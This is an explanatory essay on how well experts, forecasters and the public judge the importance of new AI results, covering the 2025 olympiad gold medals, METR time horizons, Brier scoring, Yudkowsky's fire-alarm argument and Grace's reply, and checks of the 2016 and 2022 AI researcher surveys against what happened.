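# How well experts, forecasters and the public judge the importance of new AI results

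## What it means to judge the importance of an AI result

Judging the importance of an AI result means deciding how much it should change one's view of what AI can do now, what it will do next and how that will affect everyone else. The result might be a record score on a test or a solution to a problem people had failed to solve. Researchers, forecasters, company staff, journalists and officials all make such judgements, and governments and investors act on them.

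OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. That was enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces OpenAI's statement that three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the mark, and that the model earned 35 points out of 42. Judging the importance of this news involves three separate judgements: what the systems showed they could do (capability), what the result implies about future results (trajectory), and what it means for mathematicians' work and for society (consequences).

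In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the research group Epoch AI concluded that the medal showed better reliability, since each model had a single submission and left no logical gaps, but gave no sign of a new ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team and rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, put the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the unsolved one at 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 two months earlier, and Google's more specialised AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. MathArena, a project that tests AI models on contest problems, had given the same six problems to models already on sale, and accounts of the results differ. The mathematician Emily Riehl wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that none of them produced a completely correct solution. Epoch AI,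 counting the best of four attempts, credited Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with one.

A sceptical essay from the same month, *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, said that time would show the value for research mathematics. But it dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Sixteen months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, obtained with Anthropic's AI system Claude (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The essay's dismissal was a poor judgement of where AI was heading, even though it is debatable whether Schmidt's deadline was met. An AI disproof of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős came in May 2026, but the Riemann proof came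 only in November.

Consequences are harder to determine. Riehl was "still not worried" that AI would replace mathematicians, because a research problem can take nine years while an olympiad takes nine hours. She also wanted AI proofs in a form that a computer program can check line by line, and thought the field had not quite reached that point. The Riemann proof arrived in that form, and McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that the volunteers who maintain the checking software certified it within a day. Yet the argument about what the proof means for mathematicians has grown. Yates thinks people will remember it as the moment AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work. De Toffoli and Duede reply in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people understanding and that this one gives none.

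Someone can therefore be right on one judgement and wrong on another. Epoch AI had good grounds for finding little new in the five solved problems, but a reader who concluded that progress was slowing would have been badly wrong. An error in one judgement can also lead to an error in another. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, offered 3:1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the year's best few, unaided and at comparable cost. By February 2026 he expected to lose. In a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he added that he had misjudged the models that already existed as well as future ones.

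In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish, for long-range forecasts, between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in common products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be correct.

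### Tests, milestones and the people who judge them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. The tasks may not measure the ability the benchmark is named for. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer distinguishes them, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A milestone is a named achievement, such as the olympiad gold medal, that people can forecast and later check.

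The time horizon is meant to measure AI progress in a more intuitive unit, the time people need for tasks that an AI system can complete. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and found that it had doubled about every seven months for six years. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to complete software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time a person needed. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and a stricter version uses 80%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take, and the system usually finishes faster. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of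 similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The judges fall into overlapping groups. An expert works professionally on AI or on the subject of the question. An insider works for a company that builds the most capable models, and may know of results that outsiders haven't seen and have a financial stake in the outcome. A superforecaster has a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, usually on geopolitics rather than AI. Studies define these groups differently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran a large tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its experts came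 from various fields relevant to those threats, and its superforecasters had shown their accuracy "over short time horizons".

### The bottleneck claim and its rivals

Many people who follow AI closely believe that poor judgement keeps the rest of the world from seeing progress coming. The bottleneck claim is that the important results are public but few people can recognise their importance, so forecasts and policy lag behind the evidence.

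Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, pointed to the muted response to OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024. On a benchmark in which AI systems repair real faults in open-source software, the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Many mainstream news sites did not mention the model, and headlines at the time suggested that AI was slowing down. Lovely feared that the public and policymakers would ignore progress they could not see for themselves. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained of a similar gap between progress and perception, which he attributed partly to people judging AI by a free chatbot they had tried the year before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) extends the worry to specialists, warning that if leading researchers keep underestimating their own field, organisations and governments will prepare for the wrong pace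 of change.

These examples show that people missed things. The claim also requires that better judgement would have produced better forecasts, which the examples do not yet show. For that to be true, some people would have to interpret the same public evidence reliably better than others, and forecasts would have to improve when those people made them or advised on them. There are also four alternative explanations, and more than one may be true.

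There may be too little evidence to judge a result's importance. METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In early 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, described in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* how uncertain this makes an estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Better interpretation cannot make up for the missing measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may act too early on weak evidence or too late on good evidence. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) falls between this explanation and the bottleneck claim. It argues that decision-makers rarely lack technical detail and that a benchmark score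 alone tells them little about their own situation. But it proposes collecting more evidence, of the kind that doctors collect on a drug after it goes on sale.

The best evidence for judging an AI result may be private. OpenAI said that for several months it would not release anything as capable at mathematics as its olympiad model. Gregor Dolinar, president of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped. Outsiders judging the medal therefore had to rely on the companies' accounts of it.

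Forecasters may also have spent their effort on the wrong questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) cites a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus whose opening questions included how many language-processing papers researchers would post online. An accurate answer would not have helped anyone make a particular decision. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site needs a criterion it can check, so it replaces "human-level AI" with something narrower and usually easier to reach. The site's forecasts then look earlier than those of people answering the broader question.

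The remaining explanation is that AI spreads slowly, so someone can judge a result correctly many years before it has effects. Sarma and colleagues note that after American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors, though they add that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. If AI does spread slowly, an official who sees a striking result and expects little to change soon may have understood it correctly.

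### Why importance has no answer key

There is no answer key for how important the olympiad medal was, as there is for a benchmark question, partly because a result's importance depends on what one believed before. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI gold medal by 2025 and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The medal was a shock to anyone who still held those views in July 2025, but it was close to expected for Epoch AI, which had watched the models improve all spring. Even someone who updates by Bayes' rule has to start from their earlier beliefs. Judgments of importance also depend on values. Yates disagrees with De Toffoli and Duede about what proofs are for, so no further check of the Riemann proof would settle their dispute.

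Studies of judgement therefore use substitutes, things that someone can look up later.

| Substitute | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Later scores | Whether AI systems kept improving on similar tests | The test saturates, or companies train their models for it |
| Resolved milestones | Whether a named achievement happened by a set date | Specialists may learn little from it by the time it happens |
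| Citations | How much other researchers noticed a paper | Attention follows fashion and builds up slowly |
| Revenue | What customers paid for | Sales also depend on pricing and competition |
| Prices | What investors expect | Interest rates and market mood move them too |

Financial measures are rough substitutes for importance, as a bet between two members of an online forum shows. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as any two of three events: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which the chipmaker Nvidia sold less than $8.5 billion to data centres. They admitted that many possible criteria could be met for reasons other than a crash. Sarma and colleagues put more trust in financial measures, because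 investors lose their own money when they are wrong. But they warn that people with a stake in AI could manipulate prices in small prediction markets on distant events.

### Scoring a forecast

Milestones have one great advantage, which is that they allow arithmetic. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (The original version, as Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, notes, is twice this number.)

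Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that an AI system will pass a certain exam this year, and it passes. If forecasts are scored by squared error, where lower is better, the forecaster who said 50% scores (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25, the one who said 10% scores 0.81, and the one who said 2% scores 0.96. Had the system failed, their scores would have been 0.25, 0.01 and 0.0004. The 2% forecaster therefore does 0.15 worse than the 10% forecaster if the system passes, but less than 0.01 better if it fails. With the same forecasts on other questions, the 2% forecaster would need about sixteen where the event doesn't happen to make up for one where it does.

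Squaring the error rewards honesty. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the average score over many such questions is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from chance, and the forecaster can't change it. The second is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best in the long run by stating the probability they believe.

It can take many questions for a better forecaster to reliably outscore a worse one. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 separate questions between a forecaster whose probabilities were typically 10 percentage points off the true ones and another whose probabilities were typically 15 points off. The better forecaster won only about three-quarters of the time.

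Correlation between questions makes this much worse. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) point out that a hundred events which all happen or all fail together carry no more information than one event. In another of their examples, many questions share a single hidden probability, which is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. The correct forecast for each question is then 1/2, but one rival always says 1/4 and another always says 3/4. Over a long series, the perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.25, while whichever rival guessed the hidden probability averages about 0.19. The perfect forecaster loses to a lucky one, and adding more questions of the same kind makes this more certain. For the selection method they study, the number of questions that guarantees a good choice grows with the square of the number of events that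 move together.

AI milestones all depend on a common unknown, the general pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute could check four forecasts about AI performance from the 2022 tournament, three on benchmark scores and one on the olympiad medal. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. The experts did better on all four, but the same surge in language models drove every outcome, so the comparison is closer to one observation than four. Adding more people to each group would not help, because they would all be forecasting the same few outcomes. If progress had stalled after 2022, the superforecasters would probably have done better.

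## Arguments about whether experts can recognise an important result in time

Because there are so few independent outcomes to score, people have often relied on theory and historical analogy to decide how far to trust experts on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, made a well-known argument for distrust in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He predicted that no result would ever convince everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was close.

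### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, but nobody responded in five of the eight groups of three. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the rate fell to 10%. Yudkowsky thinks people try to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, and then take one another's calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

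Yudkowsky argues that people who think it is too early to prepare for AGI are waiting for a warning that will never come. Even people about to make a breakthrough have failed to foresee it. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Everyone else is worse placed to predict a breakthrough, because its timing depends on what the best-informed team knows, while most researchers judge by what they know themselves.

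Researchers also judge which advances are near by how hard their work is with current tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years. But work at the frontier never feels easy, because companies don't pay researchers to do easy things. Researchers can therefore learn very little about how close AGI is from the difficulty of their current work.

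Yudkowsky also suspected that people who confidently said AGI was far off had no model of progress to support the claim. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, more tentatively than before. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A recent program had scored between 50 and 60%, and a paper published soon after the conference reported 70%.

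The anecdote is weaker evidence than it first appears. When Yudkowsky wrote, the Winograd forecast still had a year to run and had not failed. The question was also hard, because answering it meant identifying the exact boundary of what was possible. A researcher can know that AGI needs many missing parts without knowing which will come next. The panellists had a reason to be careful, too, since Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was present and might have set his staff to work on whatever they named. Still, anyone who is sure what AI will not do in ten years should have some firm predictions about the next two, and most of the panel offered none.

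The historical examples in Yudkowsky's essay are also weak evidence of poor judgement, because good forecasters can be surprised too. In a comment on the essay, one reader imagined rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs arrive this way, nearly all of them will surprise even a perfect forecaster. Showing poor judgement would require a large set of forecasts in which, for example, events given a 10% chance happened far more than 10% of the time. Yudkowsky chose a few famous failures, and he concedes that people also said "decades" when it really was decades.

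### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts agreed that fear of embarrassment probably makes people slower to respond to danger. But she thought people usually escape danger without any alarm, because evidence and discussion build up and a few people risk looking foolish early.

Even real fire alarms don't work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats while an alarm rang. Grace suggests that alarms help mainly by waking sleeping people, making an unbearable noise, and showing that some authority wants everyone out. Societies have also acted on ambiguous warnings. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer and investigated it before the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their hypothesis in 1976. National bans on the chemicals responsible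 followed. Concern about genetic engineering also spread from a few researchers, despite opposition from colleagues.

The groups in the smoke may not have been hiding their fear. Participants who stayed told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire but steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a "truth gas". Grace does not take these accounts at face value, but if they are accurate, other people's calm changed how participants interpreted the evidence as well as what they were willing to do. An anonymous survey of AI experts can't correct a misreading that the whole field shares, even though it can remove the fear of embarrassment.

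Events since 2017 support part of Yudkowsky's account and part of Grace's. An undated explainer, *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a result that could serve as an alarm if people agreed on its meaning. AI systems have since reached gold-medal scores, and people disagreed about what that meant, as they still do about the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky was right about such disagreement, but he also expected the general state of uncertainty to change little until very near the arrival of AGI, and opinion has moved a long way. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That looks more like Grace's gradual escalation, although Yudkowsky allowed that forecasts might shorten just before AGI arrived. Grace herself suspects that collective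 action on AI will come too late.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. They could build one for AI by choosing benchmarks before anyone has a social reason to play down the scores, and agreeing which precautions a given score should trigger. Nobody would then need to judge a result's importance when it came out. Someone would still have to choose the right benchmark, and two old observations about AI show why that is difficult.

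### Why impressive results mislead

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Yudkowsky thinks some of this discounting is correct, though enthusiasts complain that sceptics are moving the goalposts. Nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task requires, so the impressive tasks that machines master first will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned mainly that a computer could play superb chess using techniques that were hard to apply to anything else. But when Yudkowsky read about the workings of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, he concluded that existing methods would go further towards general ability than he had expected.

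People make a mistake when they discount results regardless of how the machine succeeded. They will be right about Deep Blue but will expect too little after results like AlphaGo. People who never discount results will make the opposite mistake and expect every narrow success to lead to general ability.

The other observation is Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was easier to get a computer to play draughts or do well on an intelligence test than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. The usual explanation is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and so feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. How hard a task is for people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Anyone who relies on it will make too much of a machine's success at chess and take its failure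 at a simple chore as proof that harder things are far away.

The panellist who chose the dishwasher seems to have understood this, since a child can put away dishes. Emily Riehl relied more on human difficulty when she contrasted olympiad problems with research, and the Riemann proof followed soon afterwards. METR's time horizon also measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. This works on average, but GPT-5's results on tasks of similar length are uneven, as one would expect from Moravec's paradox.

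### Expertise as a better likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule describes precisely what it means to judge a result well. Suppose someone gives an AI capability a 10% chance of arriving within two years, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then a new result appears. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing such a result if the capability will arrive in that time, divided by the probability of seeing it if the capability won't.

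If the result had a 60% chance of appearing with the capability on its way and a 20% chance otherwise, the ratio is 3 and the odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. A more sceptical reader may think that a narrow trick could easily have produced the same result, and raise the 20% to 50%. The ratio is then 1.2, the odds become 1.2 to 9, and the probability is just under 12%.

Both readers started from the same belief and saw the same result, but they disagree about how easily AI could have produced it without the capability in question. Technical knowledge should help here, because an expert who knows how a system works should be able to distinguish a result like Deep Blue's from one like AlphaGo's. Someone who discounts every achievement always uses a likelihood ratio close to 1, which treats the result as about equally likely with or without the capability. Someone who judges by how hard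 a task is for humans uses too high a ratio for chess.

Misjudging a single result adds little to a forecaster's error. If the correct probability is 25%, a forecast of 12% raises the expected squared error by less than 0.02. But the mistakes compound. After three results that should each triple the odds, a reader who judges them correctly has gone from 10% to 75%, while one who multiplies the odds by only 1.2 each time has reached 16%. This assumes that the three results are independent evidence. A good judge would treat three records set by one new model in the same week as little more than one result, because tripling the odds for each would be an overreaction.

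Researchers can work out the ratio someone used by dividing their later odds by their earlier odds. A move from 50% to 60%, for example, implies a ratio of 1.5. This separates how people judged the result from what they believed beforehand. If two people both apply a ratio of 3, one who starts at 1% ends at about 3% and one who starts at 10% ends at 25%, even though they thought the result equally important. A small update is harder to interpret, because it may come from someone who missed the point or from a specialist who had expected the result and already raised their forecast.

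### The case against expertise

People can know a subject well without being good at predicting it. The best-known evidence comes from politics. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 28,000 predictions from 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. Participants rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between (Collins, *Expert Political Judgment*). According to Tetlock's summary in the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the experts often barely beat random guessing, and simple rules that continued past trends usually did better. Experts with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their less famous colleagues. Those who explained everything by one big idea also tended to do worse, especially on long-term forecasts in their own field.

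Experts still have some advantage over other people, who did even worse in Tetlock's research, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. In a later tournament, from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and colleagues found that the best forecasters stayed accurate across time and subjects, and that simple training improved people's accuracy. But according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions were generally about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. The tournament therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone can predict the date of an AI breakthrough ten years ahead.

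Whether Tetlock's findings apply to AI depends on the kind of prediction. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) divided predictions into those with dates, conditional scenarios, plans for building AI, and claims about obstacles or the field as a whole. They also sorted predictions by whether they rest on a causal model, a trend extended without one, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or only the forecaster's authority.

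Armstrong and Sotala drew on earlier psychological research to list the conditions under which experts perform well. The task should be repetitive, it should break down into parts, objective analysis should be possible and, most importantly, experts should quickly learn whether they were right. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive meets almost none of these conditions. Forecasting next year's benchmark score fits them much better, because the score is objective, the answer arrives within months and similar questions keep coming up. Expertise should therefore help more with predicting benchmark scores than with predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

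They also distinguished progress that comes from steady work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that needs a new insight. People predict grind fairly well but insight badly. Their example of a problem needing insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not imminent. That was correct in 2012, but the problem's age did not point to 2026.

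Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding about experts, that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. They had compared 95 dated predictions and reported that both groups favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person making it was an expert. Several people, including Moravec, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The groups do differ, but the data are sparse and the difference doesn't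 establish who is more accurate.

The popular idea that experts always put AGI about twenty years away is doubtful too. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a vote at a 2006 conference on the fiftieth anniversary of AI research. Of 123 participants, 100 said that machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Published predictions come from people who choose to name a date, and they may well expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do.

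Armstrong and Sotala also argued, without relying on the spreadsheet, that if experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their training can't be what produced the right one. Sarma and colleagues report an example from a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of famous open mathematics problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust any single expert but a weaker reason to distrust the group, because widely scattered predictions can still be informative in aggregate, as AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out.

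Trend extrapolation is a more serious challenge, because it requires no understanding of AI. Armstrong and Sotala cite Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a highly successful forecast without a causal model. Anyone could extrapolate METR's time horizon in the same way, by doubling the latest figure every seven months, without having to decide whether a result was important. In a follow-up paper based on case studies, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that models were generally superior to expert judgement.

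Even with extrapolation, experts have to choose which trend to continue. They also have to judge when it will bend and what a higher score will mean for people's jobs, which past scores alone don't show. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law seemed to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. A trend that depended on one company's spending would be much less safe to extrapolate.

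### What the data should show

The most useful comparison for the bottleneck claim is between experts' forecasts and extrapolations from past scores. If experts are more accurate over many independent questions, their judgement adds something that others could use. If they are only equally accurate, better judgement of individual results would probably not improve forecasts much. If both consistently predict slower progress than occurs, progress has sped up in a way that was not visible in past scores and that experts did not notice.

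| Argument | What the data should show if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No result will create agreement (Yudkowsky) | Experts' forecasts stay far apart after every major result | Forecasts converge after a single result |
| Concern escalates gradually (Grace) | Forecasts shift in many small steps, with no single event responsible | Forecasts stay flat for years and then jump |
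| People discount achievements out of habit (the AI effect) | Forecasts barely move after a result, and similar achievements then come sooner than people expected | The achievements that people dismissed lead nowhere |
| Human difficulty misleads (Moravec's paradox) | People expect too much after success on tasks that are hard for humans and too little after failure on easy ones, most of all if they lack technical knowledge | Errors have no connection with human difficulty |
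| Expertise gives better likelihood ratios | Experts move more than others after results that prove informative, and less after results that don't | Experts and others move by similar amounts after the same results |
| Knowledge adds little to a simple rule (Tetlock) | Experts do no better than trend extrapolation | Experts beat extrapolation on many independent questions |
| Experts need feedback (Armstrong and Sotala) | Experts have a clearer advantage on next year's benchmark scores than on distant dates | Their advantage is the same at every range |

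## Surveys of AI researchers, checked against what happened

Testing experts' judgement requires forecasts specific enough to turn out right or wrong. In 2016 Katja Grace, who later wrote the reply to Yudkowsky, led a survey that collected many of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Most worked in universities, and the median career length was six years.

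The researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as winning the World Series of Poker, folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, writing a school history essay that would earn high marks, and routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Each researcher was asked about a random selection of milestones, so each milestone drew only 24 to 52 answers. Some respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

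### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the median answers in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a laboratory could reach it within a year, so Levermore compared what AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. The researchers' probabilities implied that AI would reach about nine of the 32 milestones. Levermore judged that it had reached ten, and was 90% confident that the true number was between seven and 15.

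The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. As a group, they had the overall pace about right, since their score would have been worse if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away (0.26) or 1.5 times closer (0.29).

The first version of the analysis, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gave a score of 0.19, and a single milestone accounts for the difference from the revised score. Two days after publishing, Levermore reversed two judgements. Levermore changed the milestone for the video game StarCraft II from met to unmet, because DeepMind's program had beaten nearly all human players but not the very best, and changed the one for explaining a computer's moves in a game from unmet to met, because ChatGPT could do it. The number of milestones met stayed at ten. The StarCraft change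 didn't affect the score, because the researchers had given that milestone a 50% chance, which produces a squared error of 0.25 whether or not it is met. They had given the other only 10%, so its squared error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 milestones.

Other disputed judgements matter just as much. Levermore counted the school essay milestone as unmet, but the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted it as met in 2023. Another milestone was to beat professional game testers at every Atari game. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, thought a DeepMind program had done this in 2020, but Levermore did not. Reversing both of Levermore's judgements would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Whether AI met the milestone for writing a simple sorting program is also debatable, because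 the question allowed the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples, and the models that now write such programs had read many of them in training.

Some of Levermore's choices made the researchers look less accurate than they were. For the sorting program, the median answer was a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten. Levermore rounded down to 10% for five and a half years, although the researchers presumably meant something higher. The definition of "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to check, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done but never tried. The researchers gave a 90% chance that within six years AI would beat the best human players at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. AI had not done so by then, but perhaps only because no leading laboratory seriously tried.

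The researchers' success came mostly from getting the total about right, and little from knowing which milestones were close. AI reached four of the eight milestones they had given at least a 50% chance, and six of the other 24. Levermore shuffled the forecast dates among the milestones once and got a score of 0.31, which exaggerates how well the researchers knew the order, because the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, or nine in 32, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' 0.21.

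Despite their technical knowledge, these researchers treated what is hard for people as hard for machines, a mistake similar to those Moravec's paradox predicts. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in robotics and games. The median researcher expected AI to take five and a half years to fold laundry and 50 years to prove top-level theorems. The theorem milestone requires AI to choose its own theorems and prove them routinely without help. The Riemann proof does not strictly meet it, but a date in the 2060s already looks decades too late.

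### The same questions in 2022

Grace's team repeated the survey between June and August 2022 with almost identical questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 738 responses, from 17% of the people contacted. The team kept all the old milestones, including those that AI had arguably reached already. Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with what had happened by 2023. The dates below are those by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of reaching each milestone.

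| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | When AI reached it, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a simple sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain a computer's moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
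| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander found that the 2016 forecasts were too early about as often as too late. Nine milestones came earlier than the median date forecast in 2022, and none came later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. Their predicted order of milestones had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

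The strangest forecast was about poker. Pluribus, an AI program, had beaten top professionals in 2019, but three years later the median AI researcher thought such a victory was still five years away. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI had already done, and so imagined a harder task. Alexander tested this explanation with five milestones that AI had not reached when the survey closed but that ChatGPT met when OpenAI released it less than four months later. The researchers had predicted that those would take between four and ten years, about as long as other tasks that seemed similarly difficult.

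Those five errors are weaker evidence than they look, because all of them could come from failing to foresee one product. But that can't explain the errors about poker, the sorting program or grouping images of unfamiliar objects. AI had done all three by 2021, and many researchers seem not to have known or remembered what their own field had done. The bottleneck claim is about how well people judge a result, but this was a failure to notice results in the first place.

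Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible task, and would choose the same number in any year. If so, every forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. If respondents instead had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, the dates would not have moved. The median forecast moved by three years, halfway between the two. Respondents who always said "about seven years" for a school essay would have been exactly right in 2016 but given a poor forecast in 2022. The good score for 2016 may therefore be due in large part to when Grace's team ran the survey.

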